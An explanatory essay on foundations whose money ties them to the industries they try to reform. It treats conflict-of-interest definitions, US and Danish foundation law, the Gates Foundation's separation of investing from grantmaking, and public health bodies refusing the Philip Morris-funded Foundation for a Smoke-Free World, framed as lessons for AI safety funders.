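# Foundations tied to the industries they try to reform, and what AI safety funders can learn from them

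## How a foundation can be tied to the industry it wants to change

A foundation is a non-profit that gives money away for a public purpose, usually from its own assets. Many large foundations began with a gift from one rich person or family, often of shares in the company that had made the donor rich. Some now try to reduce harms caused by the industry their money came from, or by another industry in which they hold shares. For example, a health funder may own part of a soft-drink maker, and a climate funder may be spending money made from oil. Some AI safety funders hold wealth that rises and falls with the value of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose conduct they want to make safer.

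Any such tie of money or ownership is an entanglement. Foundations have handled theirs in very different ways. Some sell the shares, while others keep them but separate the people who invest from the people who make grants. Some refuse all industry money, and several in northern Europe own the company outright.

### How foundations invest and give

Most foundations pay for their grants with the returns on an endowment, which is a pool of invested assets. A foundation's payout is the share of its assets that it spends in a year. A foundation with $1 billion and a 5% payout spends $50 million this year and keeps the other $950 million in shares, bonds and property. So at any moment nearly all of a foundation's money is invested in companies, and the effects of those investments can matter as much as the effects of its grants.

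*Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* (Stuckler, Basu and McKee, 2011) reports that the US has more than 100,000 private foundations, with about $569 billion in assets. The paper studies five that fund global health work, and also describes how foundations in general are organised. Some have kept the management of the endowment separate from decisions about grants, to varying degrees. The Ford Foundation had an investment committee drawn from its own board, while other foundations hire outside managers or mix professional investors with board members. Founders, executives and trustees set the criteria for grants, and the board is responsible for the decisions. A foundation that wants strict separation can adopt a separation policy, under which investment managers seek returns without regard to the grant programme and grant staff have no say in investments. Even then,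 the same trustees may be responsible for both.

### Why a conflict exists before anyone misbehaves

Doctors and researchers have long taken money from drug companies, so people in medicine have thought about this problem for longer than people in philanthropy. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report on medical research and practice, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the job, such as the welfare of patients or the soundness of research. For a foundation, it is the charitable purpose. Secondary interests include money, promotion, fame and favours to friends. Policies concentrate on money because people can count it, though the report's committee did not think it more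 corrupting than the others.

A secondary interest is not wrong in itself, and a foundation needs returns to make grants. This makes its position less clear than a doctor's, because a trustee who protects the value of the endowment can honestly say that this serves the foundation's purpose. The interest becomes a problem when the foundation lets the value of its shares determine which grants it makes.

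On this definition, a conflict exists whether or not the money has swayed anybody. The committee rejected two replies that people accused of a conflict often give, that they would never let money affect them and that critics should look at their actual decisions. Outsiders can rarely establish motives, especially an institution's, and seriously trying to would be slow and intrusive. Most people affected by a decision cannot judge its merits, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Many decisions also have decent reasons on each side. This is a particular problem with foundations, since hardly anyone can prove that a foundation should have made a grant it turned down. Money can also influence people without their noticing, and the committee cited social science research suggesting that even small gifts may affect decisions.

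An organisation has an institutional conflict of interest when its own financial interest could distort the judgement its purpose requires. The Institute of Medicine's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* (2009), a later chapter of the report, lists shareholdings, patents, gifts and the private holdings of senior officials as typical causes. These conflicts are harder to oversee than an individual's. If a researcher has a stake in a drug, someone above her with nothing to gain can review the case, but a university's stake is reviewed by officers whose own standing depends on its finances. The committee therefore wanted the governing board to take charge of oversight. That would probably help a foundation less, because its board is also responsible for the investments. The committee found no systematic research on institutional conflicts or on how well policies against them work.

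### Five kinds of tie

The simplest tie is owning shares. Stuckler and colleagues found that the W. K. Kellogg Foundation, a health funder, held $4.1 billion of stock in Kellogg, the maker of cereals and snacks. A foundation in this position has less money for grants when the share price falls, so the company's prospects could influence its decisions. The foundation could also influence the company by voting its shares.

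Other organisations receive donations or grants directly from the industry. A company that donates could sway the recipient, because it decides whether to give again. It may also gain respectability from the connection, which is often part of why it gives.

An industrial foundation, also called an enterprise foundation, holds a controlling stake in a company. The foundation could influence the business because it chooses the company's directors. But the business supplies most of the foundation's income, so influence could also run the other way. Any outside investors may pressure both.

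A charity can also earn royalties through venture philanthropy, in which it funds a company's work in return for a share of the proceeds if the work succeeds. The charity could influence what the company develops, and once the product is on sale, the royalties could affect what the charity is willing to say about the price.

Finally, a foundation may be spending an old fortune made in the industry while owning none of the industry today. The companies then don't control the money, and any industry influence would have to come through founders or heirs on the board. The age of the fortune matters, because an oil magnate's great-grandchildren are in a different position from a software billionaire who has left the company but kept some of the stock.

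The table matches some well-known cases to the kinds of tie. Several foundations have had more than one.

| Tie | Cases |
|---|---|
| Holding shares | The Gates Foundation's endowment; the Rockefeller funds before they sold their fossil-fuel holdings |
| Receiving industry money | The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which took tobacco money; British gambling charities |
| Controlling a company | The Novo Nordisk Foundation; the Carlsberg Foundation |
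| Earning royalties | The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation |
| Spending a fortune the industry made | The Rockefeller funds; tech founders' foundations that pay for criticism of tech companies |

### Four questions to ask of a tie

Knowing the kind of tie does not settle how dangerous it is. Peter Adams, a researcher on addiction at the University of Auckland, proposed a test in 2007 for organisations offered money by tobacco, alcohol or gambling companies. As a summary from the University of Hong Kong explains, it rates five things: how far the purposes of funder and recipient diverge, how much the recipient relies on the money, how harmful the product is, how visibly the funder's name appears, and how direct the link is. Adams had donations in mind. Four questions cover much of the same ground and also work for shares, royalties and ownership:

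1. Who decides on the grants?
2. What does the foundation lose if reform succeeds?
3. Could other money replace this money?
4. Can outsiders check the foundation's independence?

A foundation can be tied to an industry through the people who make its decisions. Some directors of the foundations that Stuckler and colleagues studied also sat, or had sat, on the boards of food and drug companies. Foundations usually ask staff to disclose such links and stay out of related decisions, but these rules do not always cover the endowment or the appointment of board members, where the larger interests lie. Giving money through an independent intermediary reduces these conflicts, provided the intermediary has no major conflict of its own.

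One can often estimate how much a foundation would lose if reform succeeded. The Kellogg Foundation had total assets of about $7.6 billion in 2008, and something like half of that was Kellogg stock. If a public health campaign against sugary cereal had cut the company's value by a tenth, the foundation would have lost about $410 million. With a 5% payout, it would have had some $20 million a year less to give. A foundation with the same assets spread over the whole stock market would have lost very little. Reform can also raise the value of a foundation's holdings. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which campaigns against smoking, held over $800 million in Johnson & Johnson, a leading maker of products that help smokers quit. Success against tobacco might well have raised the value of those shares. This is still a conflict of interest, since the holding could lead the foundation to favor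 such products over other ways of quitting, but it gives the foundation no reason to be lenient towards cigarettes.

How freely a recipient can speak depends on whether it could replace the industry's money. Adams and Rossen, in *Reducing the moral jeopardy associated with receiving funds*, suggest that a board would criticise a source of about 5% of its income despite the risk of losing it, but that many boards would hesitate at 10% or more. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The Society of General Internal Medicine, an American doctors' association, set a similar limit, capping funding from any single health-care company at 5% of the society's operating budget. The American Academy of Family Physicians relied on industry far more. According to the Institute of Medicine committee, the academy expected about $34 million of its $80 million budget for 2006–2007 to come from the drug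 industry. Replacing that money would have raised each member's annual dues by about $600, to around $1,000, and the academy concluded that it could not afford to stop taking it. Adams and Rossen point out that organisations tend to become this reliant gradually, as they accept one grant after another.

Publication alone is a limited outside check. Stuckler and colleagues used only public information, but compiling it took considerable time and effort, and the share data were out of date by the time they finished. They could trace money and board seats but could not tell whether a link had changed any particular grant. The foundations kept their boards' discussions of grants confidential so that people could comment freely on applications. To find that out, an outsider needs either some access to the decisions themselves or a regulator who has it.

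### What the law requires in the United States and Denmark

US law regulates only some of these ties. The main rules go back to the Tax Reform Act of 1969. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026) recounts that before the act, some foundations kept most of their assets in a closely held company, reinvested the profits in it and gave little away. According to the Internal Revenue Service, Congress wanted to limit people's ability to keep control of a business by moving it into a foundation.

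A private foundation must spend a minimum amount on charitable purposes every year. The IRS's *Minimum investment return* puts this at 5% of the market value of the foundation's assets, before some adjustments. The calculation leaves out assets the foundation uses directly for its charitable work and subtracts any debt it took on to buy the rest. The Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout* adds that the value is an average over twelve months, which softens the effect of market swings. According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation that spends too little owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall, and a further 100% if it does not make up the difference within 90 days of an IRS notice. A foundation that spends more than the minimum can carry the surplus forward for five years.

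US tax law also bans self-dealing, meaning transactions between a foundation and its insiders. These insiders, legally called "disqualified persons", include large donors, the foundation's managers and their families. The IRS's *Acts of self-dealing by private foundation* includes sales, leases, loans and the use of foundation assets for an insider's benefit, with some exceptions.

The limit on business holdings most directly affects a foundation's ties to an industry. The U.S. *Internal Revenue Code § 4943* generally limits a private foundation and its insiders to a combined 20% of a company's voting stock. If the founder's family owns 12%, the foundation may own up to 8%. The limit rises to 35% if someone unconnected to the foundation has effective control of the company, and a foundation may always keep a stake of up to 2%. A foundation that exceeds the limit owes a tax of 10% of the value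 of the excess, then 200% if it still has not sold the excess. Because founders often give shares, a foundation that receives too many has five years to sell them, and the IRS can grant five more for unusually large and complicated gifts.

In February 2018 Congress made an exception, often called the Newman's Own exception after the food company that gives its profits to charity. A private foundation may now own a whole company if it holds all the voting stock, did not buy its stake, and receives all the company's net operating income each year, minus a reasonable reserve for the business. Large donors and their families may not run or work for the company. Company directors, company officers and relatives of those donors must together make up less than half of the foundation's board.

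None of this requires an investment to be consistent with the foundation's purpose. A separate rule penalises investments that "jeopardize" that purpose, but it concerns financial prudence. A health foundation may therefore own tobacco shares as long as it stays under the ceiling, and Stuckler and colleagues found that the Ford Foundation held stock in the cigarette maker Lorillard. Congress was worried about donors enriching themselves through a foundation, and it left trustees to deal with conflicts between a foundation's portfolio and its grants.

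Public charities face much looser rules than private foundations. The IRS's *EO operational requirements* distinguishes the two mainly by where their support comes from. A public charity draws more of it from the general public or government, while a private foundation relies on a few sources and on its investments. Public charities have no 5% payout requirement, and most can own any share of a company, though the limit on business holdings does apply to donor-advised funds, the accounts at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains that the OpenAI Foundation, despite its name, still qualifies as a public charity, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* notes that the payout rule therefore does not apply to it.

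Danish law lets a foundation control a company indefinitely, as the Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the brewer since 1876. It relies on supervision rather than a ceiling like the one Congress set. Eldar and Ørberg describe the main rules. At least a third of the foundation's board must be independent of the founder and the founder's family. The company must pay the foundation a reasonable income, and the foundation must spend a reasonable amount on its purposes, but the law fixes no percentage for either. A public authority enforces these rules and can replace board members, though it may not overrule the company's business decisions. When one foundation gave nothing away through years of large surpluses, citing fierce competition in its market, the authority ordered it to start distributing money. In another case, a company had paid out only 6% of its surplus, and half of that went to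 the foundation's stated purposes. The authority told the foundation to use its power as a shareholder to get a larger payout.

Eldar and Ørberg think US law guards against the wrong people. They argue that a donor with no stake in the company has little reason to corrupt the foundation, whereas outside investors have strong reason to press it for profit, and that a foundation that owns all of its company is unlikely to drift from its mission. This is persuasive when the foundation only wants income from the company to spend on something unrelated. But a foundation that wants the company's whole industry to sell less or slow down would have a conflict of interest even if it owned every share.

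## Separate investing from giving, as the Gates Foundation did

US law allows a health foundation to own shares in companies that make people ill. The best-known defence of this practice is from the Gates Foundation, which Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates set up with Melinda French Gates to work mainly on health and poverty. The foundation has a policy of keeping its investing separate from its giving. It first explained its reasons in writing in January 2007, after the Los Angeles Times had compared its investments with its grants.

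### What the reporters found

At the end of 2005 the Gates Foundation had an endowment of $35 billion, the largest in the world, and had granted nearly $1.4 billion that year. The firm that managed Gates's personal fortune also managed the endowment. Piller, Sanders and Dixon (2007), in *Dark cloud over good works of Gates Foundation*, reported that at least $8.7 billion of it was in companies whose activities conflicted with the foundation's charitable goals or its wider social philosophy. That was 41% of the holdings they assessed, which excluded government bonds.

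Their main example came from Nigeria's Niger Delta. The foundation had spent $218 million on polio and measles immunisation and research around the world, including in the delta. It also held $423 million in Eni, Shell, Exxon Mobil, Chevron and Total, which were responsible for most of the gas flares there. A local doctor blamed the flares for an epidemic of bronchitis and asthma. The plants' operators denied this, and nobody had done a definitive study.

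Those two sums are not directly comparable. The foundation had spent the $218 million, but it could sell its oil shares and get its money back. And someone who buys Shell shares from another investor gives Shell nothing. So the foundation was profiting from the companies, but it had not put twice as much into polluting the delta as into vaccinating children.

The second article, the Los Angeles Times' *Money clashes with mission*, covered housing in Seattle. Since 1998 the foundation had given $1.2 million to Solid Ground, a local charity that counsels victims of predatory lenders. It also held more than $2 million in securities from Ameriquest, a lender to people with poor credit. In January 2006 Ameriquest's parent company had agreed to pay customers $295 million to settle claims over its loans, without admitting wrongdoing. In a larger conflict, according to Piller and colleagues, the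 foundation had nearly $1.5 billion in drug companies that critics accused of keeping medicines out of poor patients' reach, and it had given more than $2 billion to fight AIDS.

To decide which companies were objectionable, the reporters relied mostly on four firms that rate corporate conduct for investors, and counted only companies that those firms ranked among the worst. They took the biggest polluters from a University of Massachusetts ranking and a Canadian magazine, and the subprime lenders from trade publications. They drew up their own list of drug companies using reports from the rating firms, Doctors Without Borders and a coalition of religious investors, then checked it with experts and against more than 40 technical papers.

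This was careful work, but the 41% is a poor measure of harm. It includes the whole value of a holding even if only a small part of the company's business was objectionable. It also covers failings that have little to do with the foundation's programmes. The newspaper's May breakdown listed about $3.1 billion in companies with poor governance. Above all, the figure lacks a benchmark. Calvert, one of the four rating firms, objected to 48 of the 100 largest US companies, so an ordinary index fund might have done about as badly. In *What Should Bill Gates Do?*, the columnist Jon Entine (2007) complained that such ratings reflect companies' images more than their performance.

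The total could also be too low, because the foundation gave no details of about $4.3 billion that it described as loans. *Questions for Gates Foundation, Nigeria Funds* (2007), a news digest, misinterpreted the total and reported that almost half of the endowment was in oil companies accused of pollution. The five companies in the delta made up little more than 1% of it. The individual cases are better evidence than the total, particularly the drug companies, whose prices directly affected patients the foundation was trying to help.

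### The foundation's response

The articles appeared on Sunday 7 and Monday 8 January. On Tuesday the foundation's chief operating officer, Cheryl Scott, promised a systematic review. She told The Seattle Times (*Gates Foundation to review investments*, 2007) that the current method was "not 100 percent effective", and that Bill and Melinda Gates would look for cases bad enough to rule out investing. On Wednesday the foundation announced the review on its website. On Thursday it replaced that notice with another, *Our Investments* (2007), in which it said it did not expect to change its approach.

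The chief executive, Patty Stonesifer, then wrote to the Los Angeles Times, which printed her letter on 14 January. *Gates Addresses the Issue* (2007), a blog post, reproduces part of it. She said that the stories of suffering had touched everyone at the foundation, but that it was "naive" to suggest an individual stockholder could stop that suffering. She argued that changing the investments would have little or no effect, and that grants were a much more direct way to help.

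Thursday's statement kept two exceptions. The foundation would not own a company whose profits depended centrally on activity it found "egregious". Piller reported in *Gates Foundation to weigh new limits* that this meant only tobacco firms at the time. Even so, the reporters had found that the foundation held at least $43 million in businesses that earned money from cigarettes, including a packaging maker and several convenience-store chains. The foundation also would not own shares that created a conflict of interest for Bill or Melinda Gates. This second rule covers the founders' private interests but not the foundation's own conflict of interest.

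### The argument for separation

The statement, the letter and the interviews contain four reasons for leaving investment managers alone:

1. The foundation does more good by making grants than by choosing shares.
2. A small shareholder cannot change a company.
3. Ratings of companies' conduct are arbitrary.
4. Lower returns would mean fewer grants.

The claim about grants rests partly on limited time and expertise. In The Seattle Times' *Gates Foundation faces multibillion-dollar dilemma* (2007), Scott said that screening investments properly would take 500 staff, and that she would rather have them work on programmes. According to the statement, subjects like lending law and pollution were outside the foundation's expertise, and other organisations already worked on them.

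Critics replied that a foundation's investments, like its grants, affect the world. The Center for Global Development's *The Gates Foundation & Policy Coherence* (2007) compared the foundation to rich countries, which affect poor ones through trade policy as well as aid. A foundation also doesn't need 500 people, because it can buy ratings. The Ford Foundation voted on more than 600 shareholder proposals a year and quietly pressed companies to change harmful policies. Gates's staff could answer that somebody still has to judge the ratings, and the statement said the Gateses would not be comfortable delegating that.

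Lack of expertise was a fair reason for the foundation to stay out of mortgage regulation, but a poor one for ignoring drug prices, because it already had expertise on AIDS drugs. It expected its own grantees to make their inventions available in developing countries at reasonable cost. The only vote against a company's management that Scott could name was on an HIV proposal that conflicted with the foundation's views on HIV policy, so its investment managers had used the programme staff's knowledge at least once without a large screening department.

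The objection to Stonesifer's point about small shareholders is that they can act together. Investors with more than $30 trillion were backing the Carbon Disclosure Project, which asked companies to report their emissions, and the Gates Foundation had not joined. Lance Lindblom, the president of the Nathan Cummings Foundation, thought the Gates Foundation's money and prestige would let it make a real difference through its votes. Stonesifer did not deny that shareholder activism had worthwhile goals, so her argument depends on her claim that grants were a better use of the Gates Foundation's effort.

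Even if she was right that selling shares has no effect on a company, the foundation refused to own tobacco stocks while conceding that this had probably not affected the tobacco companies. It must have had another reason, presumably that it is wrong for a health funder to profit from cigarettes. It therefore needed to explain why the same reasoning did not apply to the other companies in the articles.

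The foundation said that nobody can draw the line in a principled way. It asked whether a company should fail if 1% of its output goes into cigarette packaging, and how far back one should look. BP shows that the difficulty is real. Critics accused it of polluting South African neighbourhoods, yet Walden Asset Management, a leader in socially responsible investing, owned its shares and thought it one of the better-run oil companies. The Brainerd Foundation, which funds energy conservation, also decided to invest in BP after a long internal debate.

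Hard cases like BP are an argument against trying to grade every company, but only a weak one against a short list of exclusions. The tobacco rule also had borderline cases, such as the packaging maker, and the foundation kept it anyway.

Monica Harrington, a senior policy officer, said the foundation's investment managers had a single goal, which was to earn enough to keep the grants going. Years later, in The Nation's *How the Gates Foundation's Investments Are Undermining Its Own Good Works*, Charles Piller, who had led the reporting in 2007, disputed the premise that ethical investing would earn less. He pointed to an ethical fund that had beaten the US stock market by 2% over the previous three years. This is weak evidence, since some funds of every kind beat the market over three years.

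The cost of excluding investments depends on how much a foundation excludes. If the foundation had sold its $423 million in delta oil companies and the replacements had earned a full percentage point less each year, it would have lost about $4 million a year, or 0.3% of its 2005 grants. Selling all $8.7 billion of the investments the reporters objected to would have cost $87 million a year on the same assumption, or about 6% of grants. Lower returns are therefore a serious argument against excluding all of those investments, but a negligible one against excluding a few companies that directly harm the people a programme serves.

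The foundation's spending now depends less on its investment returns in the short run. Fortune's *Gates Foundation doubles down on foreign aid as U.S. government largely withdraws* (2026) reports that the foundation plans to spend $9 billion a year for five years whatever the markets do. Poor returns would still reduce its later grants, since it intends to spend everything by the end of 2045.

Separation can also protect grantmaking from bias, an argument the foundation hardly made in 2007. Grant staff who ignore which companies the endowment invests in have no reason to go easy on them. A programme officer who never thinks about Abbott's share price can push for cheap generic copies of Abbott's AIDS drug. Many foundations could use this protection, but it works only for people who handle either grants or investments, not both. Bill Gates oversaw both, and he had more influence over the foundation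 than any programme officer.

Separating investing from giving also cannot stop the investments from working against the grants. It makes the conflict harder to notice, because the people who understand the harm have no say in the investments.

### What changed after 2007

The foundation made the separation more formal. In 2006 it had already begun splitting into two legal bodies, a trust that holds the endowment and a foundation that makes the grants. Bill and Melinda Gates were the trust's trustees.

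The foundation also added an exclusion within months of saying it expected no change. In May 2007 the Los Angeles Times' *Berkshire wealth clashes with Gates mission in Sudan* reported that the foundation had $22.4 million in companies linked to the Sudanese government, while paying for the care of refugees from that government's war in Darfur. The foundation sold those holdings soon afterwards. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *If Gates Leads on Divestment, Who Will Follow?*, the Gateses told their managers to follow the approach of the Harvard, Yale and Stanford endowments. The foundation could therefore use a list that others had already drawn up, which avoided most of the difficulty with ratings.

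The Sudan exclusion did not cover the foundation's shares in Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, which the foundation did not count as Sudan-linked. Buffett had pledged the foundation $31 billion in Berkshire shares, and Berkshire held $3.3 billion in PetroChina, whose parent was the biggest company in Sudanese oil. Buffett argued that a subsidiary cannot control its parent and that selling would do nothing for Sudan. Berkshire sold its PetroChina stake that October without saying why, and some analysts thought Buffett considered the stock overpriced. Piller later reported that the foundation had again invested in Sudan-linked companies, including the Chinese construction firm NORINCO International.

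The articles may have had more effect on other foundations. The Los Angeles Times' *Foundations align investments with their charitable goals* reported at the end of 2007 that the Hewlett Foundation would now vote its shares in line with its charitable aims. In January its spokesman had said that a large staff to monitor investments would only lead reporters to ask about overhead. The MacArthur Foundation adopted a formal voting policy, and the Kellogg Foundation set up a $100 million fund for investments with a social purpose. Foundation executives partly credited the January articles, though the newspaper was reporting on its own influence. Some of these steps were small. Kellogg's fund, for example, was little more than 1% of its assets.

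In 2011 Stuckler and colleagues extended the criticism of the Gates Foundation to food and drink. They pointed out that the foundation held shares in Coca-Cola while making grants that encouraged communities in poor countries to do business with the company. This problem differs from the one in the Niger Delta because a grant could raise the value of a holding. Separation is meant to prevent this kind of favouritism. The grant staff may well have ignored the Coca-Cola shares, but an outsider could not have checked.

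The trust sold its shares in Coca-Cola, McDonald's and Exxon Mobil in the last quarter of 2014. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates Foundation Divests From McDonald's, Coca-Cola, Exxon* (2015) put the three sales at nearly $2.7 billion. Earlier that year the trust had sold its stake in G4S, a British security company that human-rights activists criticised for its contracts with Israeli prisons. A spokesman said that the trust does not comment on investment decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether it sold for ethical or financial reasons. Without a stated reason, the sales also lost most of whatever influence they might have had on companies and other investors.

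The Guardian met the same silence in 2015, when it campaigned for the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical funder, to sell their fossil-fuel shares. One of its reports, *Gates Foundation's $1.4bn in fossil fuel investments* (2015), argued that the foundation had already sold shares over Sudan and G4S and avoided tobacco. The reply was that the Gates trust made all investment decisions, and the trust never comments publicly.

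Gates later wrote that he had sold all his direct holdings in oil and gas companies in 2019, and that the trust had too. He said he did not want to profit if their shares rose because the world had failed to develop clean alternatives. This reasoning is very different from the 2007 statement because it justifies selling even if selling changes nothing. But according to *Bill Gates charity trust's holdings in fossil fuel firms rise despite divestment claims*, a Guardian analysis, the trust still had $133 million in fossil-fuel producers at the end of 2020 and later bought more. Its stake in Inpex, a Japanese oil and gas company, grew from $20 million in 2020 to $139 million in 2024.

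These are small amounts for a trust of this size. The Gates Foundation Trust's *Financial Statements* show investments of $89.3 billion at the end of 2025, of which $315 million, or about 0.4%, was in energy and utility shares. The trust still owns the kinds of company that critics objected to. Arkolith's *Gates Foundation Trust 13F holdings*, which summarizes the trust's regulatory filing for March 2026, lists a Coca-Cola bottler, and HoldingsIntel's *Gates Foundation Trust* lists the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev.

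The trust's largest shareholding at the end of 2025 was Berkshire Hathaway, at $9.8 billion. This gives the trust an indirect interest in whatever Berkshire owns, which none of the foundation's announced exclusions cover. Buffett has stopped giving after contributing $48 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation*), so the stake should shrink over time.

The Gates Foundation's current page about the trust describes a stricter separation than in 2007 and lists no excluded industries. According to the page, the foundation's board and staff, except for Bill Gates, have no influence over investments and can see only the holdings that the trust must disclose publicly. Gates sits on the foundation's board and has been the trust's only trustee since Melinda French Gates resigned as a trustee in 2024.

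## Refuse the industry's money, as health bodies did with a tobacco-funded foundation

The companies in the Gates Foundation's portfolio did not choose to fund it, and none could have cut off its income over a critical grant. A foundation that depends on an industry's donations has less protection, because the donor can stop giving. Many health organisations avoid this problem with a refusal policy, a published rule against taking money from, or working with, a named kind of funder. They are strictest about tobacco. In 2017 Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro cigarettes outside the United States, promised about $80 million a year for twelve years to a new foundation that was supposed to help end smoking. Most leading public health organisations refused any involvement with it.

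### The offer

The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World started in September 2017 under Derek Yach, a former World Health Organization (WHO) official. The pledge totaled $960 million, at $80 million a year. Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, a history by critics at the University of Bath, puts the annual amount at about 1% of the company's profits and half of what it reportedly spent each year sponsoring Ferrari's racing team.

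The foundation worked mainly on tobacco harm reduction, which means getting smokers to switch to products, such as e-cigarettes, that deliver nicotine without burning tobacco. It also planned to help tobacco farmers find other crops. Philip Morris was already selling smoke-free products and said it wanted them to replace cigarettes, so the foundation could have helped both smokers and the company. Yach told a South African broadcaster that he saw the funding "less as a conflict of interest than a confluence of interest".

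The company's interests and the public's only partly overlapped. Philip Morris would gain if smokers switched to its devices, but it would lose if they gave up nicotine or if governments taxed cigarettes more heavily. In July 2017 Reuters published internal documents on the company's efforts to weaken the WHO's tobacco treaty, which included lobbying governments to send delegates from outside their health ministries. When 123 health groups asked the company to stop selling cigarettes at once, it replied that smokers would only switch to other brands.

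### Why tobacco gets special treatment

Cigarette makers began paying supposedly independent bodies for helpful research in the 1950s. Two of the best known were the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research. Van der Eijk, Bero and Malone explain in *Philip Morris International-funded ‘Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’* that both funded ordinary peer-reviewed projects, but also "special projects" reviewed by industry lawyers instead of the scientific board. This arrangement gave the companies credibility and good publicity. The Center for Indoor Air Research also drew attention away from the harm done by second-hand smoke.

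A scientist could therefore take the money, do honest work and still be useful to the companies. This is the main reason people in tobacco control don't think disclosure and peer review are enough. A reviewer can find errors in a paper but can't see which studies the funder declined to pay for. In *Why Tobacco Control still won’t publish tobacco industry funded work*, Barnoya, Cohen and colleagues (2017) argued that both safeguards had failed to stop the industry from manipulating science.

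US lawsuits later forced the industry to dissolve its main research bodies and barred the companies involved from setting up similar ones. For technical reasons, Philip Morris International was not a party to the lawsuits, although its parent company was. Joanna Cohen, Anna Gilmore and others pointed out in *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* (BMJ, 2021) that this left Philip Morris International free to start a foundation.

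Tobacco is also unusual in having a treaty that treats the industry as an opponent. Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control requires member governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. The article's guidelines describe a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between those interests and public health policy. Article 5.3 binds only governments, so universities, charities and journals that turn down tobacco money do so by choice.

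### Who refuses what

In September 2017 the WHO announced that it would not partner with the foundation, and it advised governments and the public health community not to either. It cannot give orders to governments or universities. In January 2019 Yach wrote to the WHO's executive board to propose working together. According to *Public health round-up*, the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, turned him down in front of the board and repeated the advice.

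The deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada made a narrower commitment. In a statement published on 25 January (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2018), they announced that their schools were not accepting the foundation's money or pursuing work with it. They considered its money equivalent to tobacco industry money. Dyer (2018), in *North American public health schools decline funding from tobacco funded foundation*, counted 19 schools less than two weeks later. The statement covered one funder and only the public health schools, so it did not bind a medical or business school at the same university.

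Some organisations that had already taken the money changed their minds. In 2019 BRAC, a large Bangladeshi charity, announced that it would return its grant. The University of Cape Town decided to accept no more of the foundation's money after pressure from staff in its health faculty.

Since 2013 the journal *Tobacco Control* had refused both research funded by the tobacco industry and work by authors who took the industry's money. In October 2017 its senior editors, Barnoya and colleagues, confirmed that the policy would cover researchers funded by the new foundation and that it applied to commentaries as well as studies. A scientist who accepted a grant from Yach could therefore be barred from publishing in one of the field's main journals, even for papers the grant had not funded.

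Five BMJ journals, including *Tobacco Control*, had adopted the 2013 policy. *Protecting BMJ journals content from tobacco industry influence* (2024) announced that all the publisher's journals would now exclude all industry-funded content, as well as work by authors with personal financial ties to the industry. Editors can still make exceptions, and BMJ's *Tobacco industry funding policy* gives the example of an opinion article by someone who has worked for a tobacco company. BMJ Group reported that only 8 of 40 leading medical journals banned tobacco-funded studies, including one of the ten in oncology and none of the ten in cardiology.

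Conference organisers went furthest. The 2018 World Conference on Tobacco or Health did not let people affiliated with the foundation attend at all.

### Was the foundation independent?

Yach said the foundation's governing documents fully insulated it from the tobacco industry. In 2018 van der Eijk and colleagues checked this claim against the certificate of incorporation, the bylaws and the pledge agreement with Philip Morris.

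Yach had written that no board member could have ties to tobacco companies, but the foundation's bylaws contained no such rule. They required directors to disclose financial interests in tobacco companies, and allowed the other directors to waive the conflict without outside review. The board also appointed the committee meant to oversee the science. A director had to chair it, and the board could remove any committee member without giving a reason.

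These were real gaps, but there is little sign that the foundation took advantage of the first one. Etter (2020), in *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World after two years*, reported that none of the foundation's first directors had previous connections to Philip Morris.

The way the foundation began is a more serious problem, because better bylaws could not have fixed it. Philip Morris selected Yach, paid him during the negotiations, and agreed the foundation's purposes with him in private. Yach then led the selection of the board. The pledge agreement made the money conditional on the foundation pursuing the agreed purposes, which were largely about harm reduction. Even if the directors were entirely free to choose between two studies of e-cigarettes, they could not easily have decided that harm reduction was a mistake and spent the money campaigning for cigarette taxes.

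In September 2020 the company and the foundation weakened the agreement, replacing a promise of freedom from the company's "influence, whether direct or indirect" with a promise of freedom only from "improper influence". They also added that nothing prohibited the foundation from exchanging information with the company. Permission to exchange information does not show that any exchange changed a grant, so Cohen and her co-authors went too far in thinking the changes made it clear that the foundation was not independent. But the foundation had relied on these documents to prove its independence, and it gave up the wording that best supported that claim.

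The foundation's spending also attracted criticism. Legg, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *The Philip Morris-funded Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, examined its 2018 tax return. Out of $80 million, the foundation had spent $6.5 million on research grants and $7.6 million on communications, most of which went to public relations firms, and left $47.5 million unspent. Legg and colleagues saw this as support for the view that the foundation's main use to Philip Morris was public relations.

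Yach replied that a large new foundation has high communication costs, and that the hostility had raised them further. The next year's figures partly support him. The foundation told Etter that in 2019 it spent $32 million on grants, $4 million on communications and $20 million on operations. So the 2018 comparison is weak evidence about the foundation's purpose. But not all the 2019 grants were for research, and according to Tobacco Tactics, only about one in six of that year's grantees appeared to be at academic institutions.

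In January 2021 Lourdes Liz, the foundation's former director of digital and social media, sued it in a federal court in New York. She alleged that it was working to increase the tobacco industry's profits, and that it promoted vaping by young people as part of a public relations role. The foundation asked the court to dismiss the case, but the two sides settled in June, so the court never decided whether her allegations were true.

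Critics also collected cases in which the foundation and Philip Morris seemed to act together. In January 2019 both called for cooperation between health groups and industry, in similar language and within a day or so of each other. That April, the company and one of the foundation's grantees both argued against a proposed ban on newer nicotine products in Hong Kong. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) followed the foundation from 2017 to 2021 and found marked similarities between its activities and earlier corporate attempts to influence science.

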